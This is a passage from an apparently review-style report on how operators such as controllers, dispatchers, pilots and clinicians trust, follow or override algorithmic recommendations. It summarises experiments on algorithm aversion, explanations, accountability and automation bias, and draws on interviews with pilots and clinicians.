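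All 11 experts preferred the solution with no explanation, mainly because they could understand it and decide more quickly. Six of the students also preferred it, while three preferred the heat map and one preferred the storyboard. Across both groups, participants said they understood the advice better with the solution alone than with the storyboard. The displays made no significant difference to trust. Participants thought explanations would be more useful in training and planning, where they would have time to study them. Two participants warned against introducing explanations too early in training, in case students copied the tool before developing their own way of working.

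Students trusted the advice more than experts did. According to Hurter and colleagues, experts tended to compare it with their own solution and assume that theirs was better, while students gave the two equal weight. Students were also more likely to say that a different proposal made them doubt their own. This doubt could make them more willing to correct a mistake, but also easier to mislead. The experiment measured effects on work performance by questionnaire, so it can't show which effect was greater.

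A second paper, apparently on the same 21 people, is more favourable to explanation. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, found that the heat map lowered mental workload, measured from brain activity, and made both experts and students more willing to use the tool. Hurter and colleagues had found that the display without explanation was significantly more acceptable than the heat map. Neither paper is conclusive, because the group was small and the two reached opposite conclusions about willingness to use the tool.

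### Scoring the chosen route

The European experiments recorded whether controllers took the advice and what they thought of it, but not whether their final choice was better than the alternatives. Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, scored the choices. In this FAA study, 16 volunteers rerouted flights around severe weather using a tool that recommended one or more routes. Each route earned points based on its weather, delay, and the congestion it caused in the participant's own airspace and in neighboring airspace. The researchers and traffic-management experts had set the weights for these factors, so the best route was known in advance.

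The researchers varied how reliable the tool was and how much other work participants had to do. An unreliable tool did little harm when the workload was light, because participants had time to compare the routes themselves. Under a heavy workload they relied more on the tool, and their scores fell when it was unreliable. The increase in acceptance that MUFASA found in busy traffic could therefore be harmful if the advice is poor.

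Half of the participants also learned how the tool produced its recommendations and when these were likely to be unreliable. The training did not improve their scores when they worked without the tool, and it made little difference when the workload was light. Under a heavy workload, the trained participants chose better routes than the others. They appear to have learned when to trust the tool. This result supports the view of TAPAS and ARTIMATION participants who wanted explanations before live work. The training may have worked better than the general warning in the German diversion experiment because it explained when the tool was likely to go wrong.

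None of the volunteers had experience in traffic management, and each training group had only eight people. Traffic managers might spot bad advice more easily. They might also disagree with the scoring, as MAHALO's controllers disagreed about how far apart aircraft should pass.

### The cost of imitating the controller

A tool that copied a controller perfectly might save time, but it would not improve the solution. Suppose an optimised solution saves 100 lb of fuel compared with the controller's usual one, and controllers who reject advice use their usual solution. If controllers accept optimised advice 57% of the time, as they did their colleagues' solutions in MUFASA, the advice saves an average of 57 lb per conflict. Imitation saves no fuel, even if controllers accept it 75% of the time. A compromise that would save 50 lb and is accepted 66% of the time saves an average of 33 lb. If acceptance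 falls steadily as advice moves away from the controller's habits, a compromise can save more fuel than fully optimised advice only when controllers accept the optimised advice less than half as often as imitation.

This calculation treats each conflict separately, but a controller who keeps rejecting a tool's advice may stop looking at it, and the savings would then disappear. The MUFASA follow-up therefore suggests introducing a tool with advice close to the controller's own, then moving gradually towards better solutions as trust develops. These experiments were too short to test that. Westin also warns that personalised advice can increase trust and acceptance regardless of how reliable the tool is. Trust gained this way would not be calibrated in Lee and See's sense.

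A tool that imitates a controller can also repeat the controller's errors. If a controller tends to overlook the next aircraft along the new path, a tool trained on their decisions may propose the same turn they would have chosen. A controller who took this as confirmation would be counting their own judgment twice, because the tool learned only from their decisions.

A controller's habits may reflect something missing from the optimiser's objective. Experts in ARTIMATION said they sometimes changed the paths of several aircraft to avoid penalising one flight too heavily, while the algorithm tended to change fewer. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) caution that a solution can be optimal in the abstract but less suitable in a particular situation. They also accept that copying one controller may make the whole system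 perform worse, and recommend checking personalised advice against performance targets. Teamwork matters too, because controllers often work in pairs and hand traffic over to one another, which is easier when they solve problems in similar ways.

A tool could follow the controller's preference on one setting and optimise the rest. Westin and colleagues suggest trying this with passing distance. If a controller likes aircraft to pass 8 miles apart, the tool would minimise the extra distance flown while keeping them at least that far apart. It would never accept a preference below the legal minimum. It could also report how much extra flying the wider margin required, so the controller could decide whether it was worth it. A trial would need to measure the distance flown and any later conflicts, as well as how often controllers accept the advice. Some of the advice would need to be faulty,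 because controllers who find a tool's advice familiar may accept more of its mistakes.

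## Laboratory experiments on trust, explanation and accountability

The experiments with pilots and controllers were small and often changed several features of a tool at once. Psychologists and economists can test hundreds of students or online workers and vary one feature at a time, such as whether people see a model make a mistake. In most of their experiments, however, a predictive model gives participants a forecast, such as a student's exam rank, and they decide how far to rely on it. Only a few experiments test systems that recommend an action.

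### Seeing a model make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 people, some in a university laboratory and some online. In three experiments, participants used application files to forecast how well MBA students had done. In the other two, they ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers. Their forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than a statistical model's for the students, and 90% to 97% more for the states, although the model had the same information.

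In four of the experiments, participants first saw how accurate the model's forecasts were, how accurate a person's were, both, or neither. They then chose whether the model or the person would determine their bonus. The person was usually the participant, but in one experiment it was someone else.

Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even though 83% of those who saw both the model's and the person's results had seen the model do better. The reported statistics imply that seeing both reduced the share betting on the model by about 40 percentage points in the first experiment and by roughly 12 to 24 points in the other three. Seeing the model's errors reduced confidence in the model in all four experiments, while seeing a person's larger errors reduced confidence in the person in only one.

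Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, because people had expected too much of it. In the largest experiment, participants who had seen no results thought the model would place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed six. They also overestimated themselves, expecting to get 17 right when people averaged about two. But high expectations don't fully explain why participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Among those who still thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 55% of those who had seen its results bet on it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't.

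### Why other experiments find the opposite

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a final estimate. Logg and colleagues measured

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first guesses 140, receives advice of 160 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 50%.

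Logg and colleagues gave every participant in a given task the same advice and changed only its label. When 202 people estimated how heavy a man was from a photograph, they gave the advice a weight of 45% if it was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 30% if it was labelled as coming from other people. The gap was similar when people predicted the chart positions of songs (37% and 21%) and whether two strangers would be attracted to each other (38% and 26%). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average they expected participants to give more weight to advice from other people.

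The two sets of experiments are compatible. Logg's participants never learned how accurate the advice had been, and without that information Dietvorst's participants also tended to favour the model or were indifferent. People's choices also depend on the alternative to the algorithm. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline-passenger task with 403 people, none of whom had seen any results. The model was chosen by 88% when the alternative was another participant's forecast and by 66% when it was their own.

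The kind of task may also matter. Earlier studies that Logg and colleagues review found that people preferred their friends' recommendations to an algorithm's for books, films and jokes, where there is no outside standard of accuracy. A planned route has measurable results, so this source of aversion to algorithms should be weaker in dispatch.

Operators usually compare a program's advice with their own judgement and see some of its results, and both conditions make algorithm aversion more likely. Operators also get less complete feedback than laboratory participants, who could see the model's error and their own on the same case. A dispatcher, for example, sees only how the chosen route turned out.

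People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the advice came either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that averaged the estimates of 314 people. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have moved halfway towards the single person's estimate and all the way to the average. They moved 24% of the way towards the person's estimate and 34% of the way towards the average, so they fell further short of the right amount with the algorithm even though they relied on it more.

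Logg and colleagues compared 70 people who worked in US national security with 301 online workers. The professionals relied less on advice, giving it little weight whether or not it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. When it was labelled that way, their forecasts were less accurate than the online workers'. However, the accuracy result rests on only three forecasts, and the advice on one was poor. It gave a 12% chance of sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of 2016, and the sanctions were imposed on 29 December.

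### Keeping the right to change the answer

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked whether people would use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. Participants knew the model's average error. For 20 forecasts, they chose between using the model and relying entirely on their own judgment. The table shows the share who chose the model.

| Permitted changes | Exam ranks, 288 people in a laboratory | Airline passengers, 1,040 people online | Exam ranks, 816 people online |
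|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% | 47% |
| Replace up to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | 77% | not tested |
| Adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles (5 ranks for airline passengers) | 76% | 75% | 71% |
| Adjust every forecast by up to 5 percentiles | not tested | not tested | 71% |
| Adjust every forecast by up to 2 percentiles | not tested | not tested | 68% |

The size of the permitted adjustment had no detectable effect on people's willingness to use the model. Those who could move a forecast by only two percentiles were almost as willing to use it as those who could move it by ten. Because small adjustments reduce accuracy very little, these groups also made more accurate forecasts than the group that had to either accept the model's forecasts unchanged or not use them at all.

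A dispatcher who changes a northern route to a southern one replaces the recommendation rather than adjusting it slightly. The closest match in these experiments is the condition in which people could replace up to ten of the model's forecasts, and its results are less encouraging. In the airline task, 77% of this group chose the model, but the group as a whole was no more accurate than the group that couldn't change any forecasts. Some people replaced good forecasts with much worse ones. The limit of ten resembles the override budget that Pokharel and colleagues modelled, and people who chose the model used an average of 7.4 replacements in the airline task and 8.5 in the exam task.

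*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a program that recommends actions, in which 300 participants ran firms in a pricing game. In each round, two firms sell the same product to 60 customers, who buy from the cheaper firm and will pay up to 4. If both firms charge 4, each earns 120. If one charges 3 instead, it takes every customer and earns 180.

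The program starts by charging 4. If either firm departs from that price, the program charges 1 until both firms have charged 1, and then returns to 4. Undercutting a rival that uses the program therefore earns 180 in one round and 30 in the next, a total of 210, while charging 4 in both rounds earns 240.

A third of the participants could hand their pricing to a program for a whole game. Another third could adopt the program as an adviser and override any of its prices, and the rest had no program. On average, 53% adopted the program when its decisions were binding and 82% when they could override them. Participants who could override the program often did. When it recommended a price of 4, they followed it between 50% and 79% of the time, depending on the game. Each firm earned 120 per round when both adopted the binding program, compared with about 69 when both adopted it as an adviser.

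Normann and colleagues think people may accept an algorithm in principle but remain averse to its individual recommendations. Players in their game may instead have overridden the program because they wanted to beat the other player or doubted that the other player would follow it, and the results can't separate these explanations. A dispatcher choosing a route around a storm has no such rival. The overrides also helped customers, because the program was keeping prices high. In the last game, the average price was about 2.2 with the advisory program and 3.1 with no program.

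The experiments all show that deciding to use a program is separate from deciding to follow its advice. An airline's report that most dispatchers use its planning program therefore does not show that they follow the program's recommendations.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad, using three tasks in which an AI system was about as accurate as the participants. People did better with the AI's help, but adding explanations didn't improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

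When operators accept more recommendations, both good and bad, they can make fewer mistakes but lose more money. Suppose 80 of 100 recommended routes are good and 20 are bad, and an explanation raises acceptance of both by ten percentage points. Dispatchers accept eight more good routes and two more bad ones. Using the earlier figures of $400 for a needless detour and $20,000 for a diversion, the airline saves $3,200 on the good routes and loses $40,000 on the bad ones.

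*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of explaining a model's predictions and letting people adjust them. The 280 online participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time, and could choose to use a model that was off by about 80 bicycles on average. About half saw graphs of how each input affected the model's predictions. Allowing people to adjust the predictions by up to 50 bicycles raised the share who chose the model from 51% to 74%, much as in the earlier experiments. The graphs raised it only from 60% to 64%, which was not statistically significant.

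The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 18. Participants who saw the graphs also made slightly smaller errors, averaging 109 bicycles compared with 116, but Bohlen and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting an effect this small would take 1,289 participants.

On average, participants would have done better to leave the model's predictions unchanged. The most accurate group, which saw the graphs and could change the predictions freely, still had an average error of 97 bicycles. However, 68 participants did beat the model, and all but one of them had seen its predictions.

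The graphs described the model in general, and participants saw them before making any predictions. The experiment is therefore a weak test of explanations for particular decisions, such as why a program rejected the far-north route. Simpler models may not help either. Bohlen and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others (2021) in which people were not necessarily more likely to follow a simple, readable model than a complex one whose workings they couldn't see.

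### Committing to an answer before seeing the advice

If people accept explanations without examining them, a designer can try to make them think before accepting them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to do this in *To Trust or to Think*. In one design, people had to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation. In another they had to wait for it, and in the third they saw it only if they requested it. The AI suggested changes to a meal to reduce its carbohydrate content, so the study tested recommended actions.

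In an experiment with 199 people, the three designs reduced overreliance on the AI compared with ordinary explanations. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others, so they may help least where operators are inclined to avoid that effort.

Committing to an answer first may also make people cling to it. Logg's participants always gave an estimate before they saw the advice, and in the photograph task they moved less than halfway towards advice that was only one pound off. In the 2018 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, one group saw the model's forecast before entering their own and could use it as they liked. Their exam forecasts differed from the model's by an average of 8 percentiles, compared with 19 for people who did not see it, which means that seeing the forecast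 first closed more than half of the gap. The two studies used different tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The extra time matters when operators are busy. If a dispatcher needs three minutes to choose a route unaided and receives two recommendations for each of fifteen flights, choosing a route before seeing each recommendation takes 90 minutes. An airline could limit the requirement to cases where accepting a wrong recommendation could do serious harm, such as a route close to a severe storm. But it would then depend on the program to identify those cases, and the program's assessment of the storm might be wrong.

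### What people are accountable for

Experiments on accountability grew out of research on automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's wrong advice or miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students performed a simplified flying task. They kept a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses.

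The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. The table shows the average number of events each group handled successfully. For the group without the aid, the figure for the six wrong-instruction events is inferred from the group's total score.

| Type of event | With the aid | Without the aid |
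|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events for which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved the students' total score, but it also led them into mistakes that people without it almost never made. Students with the aid had about 11 more successes on ordinary events and about 6 fewer on events where the aid failed. If a mistake on an event where the aid failed is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on an ordinary event, the students would have been better off without the aid. The ratio is rough because Skitka counted any response to an event where the aid failed as a success but required the correct response to ordinary events.

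The students estimated that the aid was about 82% reliable, when the true figure was 94%, so overestimating it does not explain these mistakes. They followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, yet a questionnaire would have shown that they trusted it too little.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, then tested whether students would make fewer such errors if they expected to justify their performance. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Accountability for other parts of the work, such as responding quickly, did not have this effect. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect dispatchers to check more when an airline judges them by flights planned per shift, which is a measure of speed.

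The result did not clearly hold for professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and made fewer errors. This finding came from a post hoc analysis, and careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, without one causing the other.

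Pilots may also have responded less because they already answer to an airline and a regulator, so an experimenter's request to justify a simulated flight adds less accountability than it does for a student. The team's earlier paper, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), also reports results by how accountable people felt. A dispatcher who is responsible under the rules may still not feel responsible when looking at a finished plan. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings warns that a system which weakens its users' sense of responsibility could erode accountability. This is a design argument with a military emphasis, not an experimental result.

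Wilkins remarks in a thesis that there is surprisingly little research on accountability in work with automation, and the evidence remains thin. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) reports a more recent experiment in which 40 participants worked alongside an AI system, with neither in charge of the other. Accountability increased sharing. Sharing is a form of cooperation, and people can cooperate more with a system without getting better at catching its mistakes.

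None of these experiments reproduces the one-sided penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, where people suffer more for a mistake if they overrode the advice than if they followed it. Asking students to justify their accuracy penalises both kinds of error. An employer that asks for a written reason only when someone overrides the program creates a different incentive, so the student results shouldn't be used to defend that policy.

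### When a person and a model do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

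People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The comparison with people alone matters more in work where the law requires a person to decide, because an employer can't choose to use the AI by itself. The other comparison shows how much that requirement may reduce accuracy.

The outcome of combining people with AI depended heavily on which performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One set of experiments illustrates the difference, using systems that were right 73% of the time in each task.

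| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI. If this explanation is right, people working with AI will do worse than the AI alone more often as AI improves. AI has improved a great deal since June 2023, so the pooled average may already be too favourable to the combination of people and AI on tasks that AI now does better than people.

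A poor average also doesn't mean that every operator should defer to the program. A dispatcher may estimate fuel burn less accurately than the program but know better which airports are filling up. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend giving the person and the program the parts of the task each does better, but only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance. The combined result of those three was positive, at 0.22, but far from statistically significant.

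Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to the pooled results. Vaccaro and colleagues' proposal that researchers pay less attention to both seems too strong, because the analysis mostly compares different experiments, which also varied in their tasks, systems and participants. Explanations could have helped in some experiments and misled people in others, with the effects cancelling out in the average. The result is still evidence against the idea that adding any explanation will usually improve decisions.

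Göndöcs, Horváth and Dörfler later reviewed empirical studies from 2018 to 2024 to examine what influences the performance of people working with AI. Their synthesis is qualitative, so it doesn't update the pooled estimates.

### From students to licensed operators

Participants' expertise also made no significant difference in the meta-analysis. This is mild support for applying laboratory results to professionals, but the experiments varied so much that a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. The direct comparisons are less reassuring. National-security staff took less advice than online workers, and imposed accountability changed students' behaviour but had no detectable effect on pilots' behaviour.

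Experiments with students are best at showing that a cause can have an effect. They show, for example, that seeing a model make an error can put people off it even when it is still the better choice, and that people can follow wrong instructions from an aid they rate as unreliable. They are much less useful for predicting rates. The 74% who chose an adjustable bicycle model were deciding whether to use it at all, while a dispatcher may have to use the airline's program. In most of the forecasting experiments, participants also had the same information as the model, so nearly every large departure from it was likely to be a mistake. This design excluded good reasons a dispatcher may have to depart from the program, such as information from a recent call to an airport.

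## What operators say in interviews and surveys

Interviewers can ask operators why they override recommendations, including reasons that most laboratory experiments exclude. But many of the people they asked had only seen a demonstration of the tool, and people don't always act as they say they would.

### Pilots on tools for choosing a diversion airport

In *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed three pilots two mock-ups of a tool to help with diversions. One ranked nearby airports using criteria the pilot had set. The other highlighted possible problems at each airport throughout the flight but made no recommendation. The researchers clicked through an example over a video call, so the pilots didn't use either mock-up themselves.

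All three pilots said they would use such a tool only if they could rely on it. The researchers asked what they would do if the airport that looked best lay in a no-fly zone that the program didn't know about. One pilot replied that a system with so much influence on the decision must recognise such things. Another said that if he had to worry about missing information, he wouldn't use the tool, because it would occupy him more than making the decision himself. The pilots wanted someone to guarantee the tool's reliability beforehand, rather than having to judge it from its explanations during an emergency.

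This makes sense when checking takes a lot of time, since a very reliable tool needs little checking and an unreliable one may take more time than it saves. But a guarantee normally covers average performance. A tool that is right 99.9% of the time could still be wrong almost every time its data is missing an airport closure, and the pilot would have no warning of the error.

Zhang, Storath and colleagues interviewed eight pilots for *Resilience Through Appropriation* (2023), seven from German airlines and one with a fighter background who also test-flies passenger aircraft. The first three pilots appear to be among them, since several quotations are the same, so this isn't independent confirmation. Seven of the eight said they would use the tool only if it was reliable. Six said they would still double-check it, and five would make their own decision before consulting it.

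The researchers explain this apparent contradiction by appropriation, in which people adapt a tool to their own purposes, including ones its designers didn't expect. One pilot would use the program as a co-pilot who might mention something the crew had missed. Another imagined entering a fictitious medical emergency during a quiet flight to see what the options would be. Five wanted to be able to hide airports they had ruled out. Four said they would need to get used to the tool in normal flight. One of them had diverted four or five times in twelve years, so he would use a tool reserved for diversions about once every two or three years.

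Appropriation describes what these pilots want, but they would still have to judge the program's advice. A pilot who consults it only to confirm a choice of airport must decide what to do when it recommends a different one.

Small samples can also give the wrong impression of what operators prefer. After three interviews, Storath and colleagues reported that pilots seemed to favour the mock-up that only highlighted problems. Among all eight pilots, five preferred the mock-up that ranked airports and two preferred the one that only highlighted problems. The five liked it mostly for the ranking and the less cluttered screen, and four of the eight pilots said they hadn't noticed much difference in what the two mock-ups did.

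### Pilots who had used a recommender

Dao, Koltai and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of a recommender system for single pilot operations*, surveyed 35 airline pilots who had used a working program, NASA's Emergency Landing Planner. The pilots sat at a ground station and helped a lone pilot in the air deal with simulated emergencies. The program, the forerunner of the planner in the 2016 transparency experiment, gave the pilots on the ground a ranked list of airports and runways. They filled in a questionnaire after each trial, for a total of 210.

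Pilots agreed on 60% of trials that the planner had made the emergency easier to handle. On 73% they said they understood why it had ranked its first choice highest, but in the debriefing many asked for better explanations. One pilot had "no clue" why the planner had picked its recommendations, and another wanted to know why it hadn't chosen the closest airport. Dao and colleagues suggest that pilots may have understood the choices from their own experience. A pilot can often guess why a long runway in good weather comes first without knowing how the planner weighed runway length and weather.

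The questionnaire is weak evidence of whether the pilots would have accepted the advice, because the crew had to follow a script and take the top recommendation in the end. Dao and colleagues looked instead at how many alternatives the pilots considered. More than 80% considered at least one other airport or runway, and 43% of those considered only one. The researchers took the limited checking as a sign of reasonable trust, and thought that checking at all might be a sign of calibrated trust. Almost any amount of checking would fit one of these interpretations. To show calibration, the study would have needed some poor recommendations and a record of whether pilots checked those more.

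### Reasons for overriding

The published research seems to include no comparable interviews with dispatchers. Akhtar describes the time pressure of the job from experience, and managers at Alaska Airlines have described how their dispatchers use Flyways, but neither account is a survey of dispatchers. The reasons below come from pilots, clinicians and compliance analysts.

Many of the operators' doubts concern facts that the program lacks. One pilot interviewed by Zhang and colleagues gave the example of landing gear that won't lower. He would need to know whether the airport's fire service could lay a foam carpet and evacuate 180 people, and he doubted that any system could cover all such facts.

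In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) found similar objections in intensive care. They observed and interviewed six care teams, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud while treating four patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each had some form of AI help on three of the four cases. For one patient, the AI favoured giving neither fluids nor drugs to raise blood pressure. One physician rejected this because the patient might have a kind of kidney failure that calls for a higher blood pressure. Another doubted that there was enough data for AI to make treatment decisions about patients with both conditions.

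Pilots also worried about old data. One wanted to know whether the information was new or half a day old, and another asked for links to the original source. None of the eight pilots asked how the algorithm worked. Showing these pilots when the data was last updated might help them more than describing the model, and it would be much easier.

Operators sometimes have different goals from those the program was designed to meet. A clinician in a neurological unit told Sivaraman and colleagues that protecting the brain could take priority over the blood pressure target in the sepsis protocol. Some physicians found predictions of death useful, while one thought more about how to get patients off blood pressure drugs. Others agreed with the recommended treatment but wanted to try something milder first. A log that compared only the recommendation and the prescription would record this as an override,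 even if the physician gave the recommended drug an hour later. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (2025) reports that cancer clinicians were generally more comfortable with standard practice, but would depart from it if they thought another treatment was better, especially to reduce side effects.

Lack of time affects whether operators use an explanation. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that flags money mules, people whose bank accounts criminals use to move money. The system first showed analysts a SHAP chart of the ten inputs that contributed most to the score. Analysts said the chart took too long to interpret and required them to know how the model defined each input. After the developers added summaries written by a language model, with phrases such as "a sudden spike in inflows", analysts said they could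 decide sooner whether an alert deserved a closer look.

The developers received this feedback about their own system, and a view formed sooner isn't necessarily better. They also cite a study in which over 90% of non-experts found such summaries convincing, but a summary of a wrong score could be just as convincing.

Fear of blame came up mainly as a reason to follow advice. One pilot told Storath and colleagues that if something went wrong, he could show a judge a screenshot of the certified tool and say he had followed it. This matches the one-sided penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. In the sepsis study, physicians dropped a plan on four occasions after seeing that few colleagues had chosen it for similar patients. They may have feared standing out, or taken their colleagues' choices as evidence.

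### Stated trust and actual behaviour

People often say that explanations would make them trust a system more. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), 79% of acute-care clinicians agreed that understanding how AI produces its output increases trust, while 47% agreed that AI gives reliable and accurate insights. The margins of error imply about 60 respondents. The study interprets the gap as a sign that trust depends on transparency, but the two questions are about different things. A clinician could think that explanations increase trust but that, from experience, the systems are unreliable.

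Trust scores only weakly predict who will rely on a system. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. In NASA's 2016 experiment, explanations raised pilots' trust but had no detectable effect on acceptance.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports a much stronger relationship. Participants rated their trust after each problem, and the researchers compared these ratings with how often participants who initially disagreed with the AI on the next problem switched to its answer. But the researchers averaged the responses at each level of trust, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Suppose equal numbers of responses fall at each of ten trust levels, and acceptance rises evenly from 40% at the lowest level to 60% at the highest. The ten averages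 would correlate perfectly with trust, but individual decisions would correlate with it at only about 0.13. A manager could then use trust scores to predict how a large group's acceptance would change, but not what a particular dispatcher would do next.

Pilots' stated intentions have a similar problem. Five of the eight interviewed pilots said they would decide before consulting the tool. In the later Hamburg experiment by Zhang and colleagues, only three of the eight pilots given recommendations worked through the options themselves. The groups are too small to show that pilots overstate their caution, but an airline shouldn't count on what pilots say they will do as a safeguard.

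People may also fail to notice how advice affects them. Many physicians in the sepsis study agreed with the AI but said it did not influence their decisions. For one patient, every version of the AI display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw one of these displays, 12 considered starting diuretics, compared with one of the six who had no AI. If the displays had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise about 7% of the time. Nine of the 12 prescribed the drugs. A physician who says the AI merely agreed with an existing plan may be right, but finding out whether this is true of physicians in general requires a comparison group.

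Another experiment, reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), compared physicians' opinions of explanations with where they looked. The researchers asked 38 intensive-care physicians to prescribe for a mannequin before and after seeing a recommended dose that was deliberately safe or unsafe. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations also counts cases in which the physician asked for a senior opinion without stopping the recommendation.

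Eye-tracking worked for 19 of these physicians. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) found that the physicians looked at the AI screen about 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but mainly at the recommendation and not at the four explanations beside it. The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but their ratings of each kind of explanation did not correlate with how often they looked at it.

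With only 19 physicians, the experiment could have missed a real correlation. Looking is also an imperfect measure of use, since a confusing chart may attract more attention than a clear one. But Nagendran and colleagues cite their earlier prescribing experiment, in which ratings of usefulness poorly predicted what physicians did. High ratings are therefore not enough to show that an explanation helps people catch unsafe advice.

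Even the reason an operator gives while overriding a recommendation can be unreliable. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a 2013 study of drug-interaction alerts in primary care, compared clinicians' stated reasons with patients' charts. In 121 overrides that the researchers considered appropriate, the clinician had promised to monitor the patient as recommended, but only 43 of these patients (35.5%) received that monitoring. Some clinicians may have forgotten, while others may have picked the quickest way past the alert. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023), a promise to monitor was the most common reason for overriding, given for 33% of overridden alerts. A hospital that assumed clinicians kept these promises could greatly overestimate how many patients were being monitored.

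### What an interviewer can learn that a log cannot

Override logs often contain no usable reason. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) covers about 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Staff gave no reason for 38% of them and chose "physician approved override" for another 43%, which doesn't explain why the physician agreed. They typed an explanation for less than 0.5%, and 68% of those entries were meaningless strings of letters.

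Email surveys may get too few replies to show how often operators disagree with a model. In *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression* (2025), researchers sent physicians 2,136 messages predicting that a patient would soon change treatment. They received 254 replies, and physicians disagreed with the prediction in 44 of them (17%). Because 88% of the messages went unanswered, the true rate of disagreement across all the messages could be anywhere from 2% to 90%. Reviewers inferred the reasons for disagreement from the patients' records. The most common was an unclear or slow change on the scans, and they found no obvious explanation for five of the disagreements.

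Interviewers can ask follow-up questions to learn why an operator made a decision. One pilot in the 2023 study diverted from Hamburg and landed at an airport on the way instead of at Hanover, his planned alternate. A flight record would show only where he landed. He explained that if half the Hamburg traffic also went to Hanover, he might have to wait in the air until he had too little fuel to go anywhere else. A designer could learn from this that pilots value keeping a second option open, which a model that ranks airports one at a time might not account for.

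But the interviewers had asked for a particularly challenging diversion, so these accounts can't show how often traffic matters. Pilots also knew how the flight had ended when they explained their choice, and may have remembered their reasoning as clearer than it was. Observing people at work avoids some of these problems. Procter (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, draws on an ongoing study of UK air traffic controllers at work and argues that research on requirements for trustworthy AI usually overlooks how people deal with problems of trust in their everyday tools. In an interview, controllers might not think to mention how they do this.

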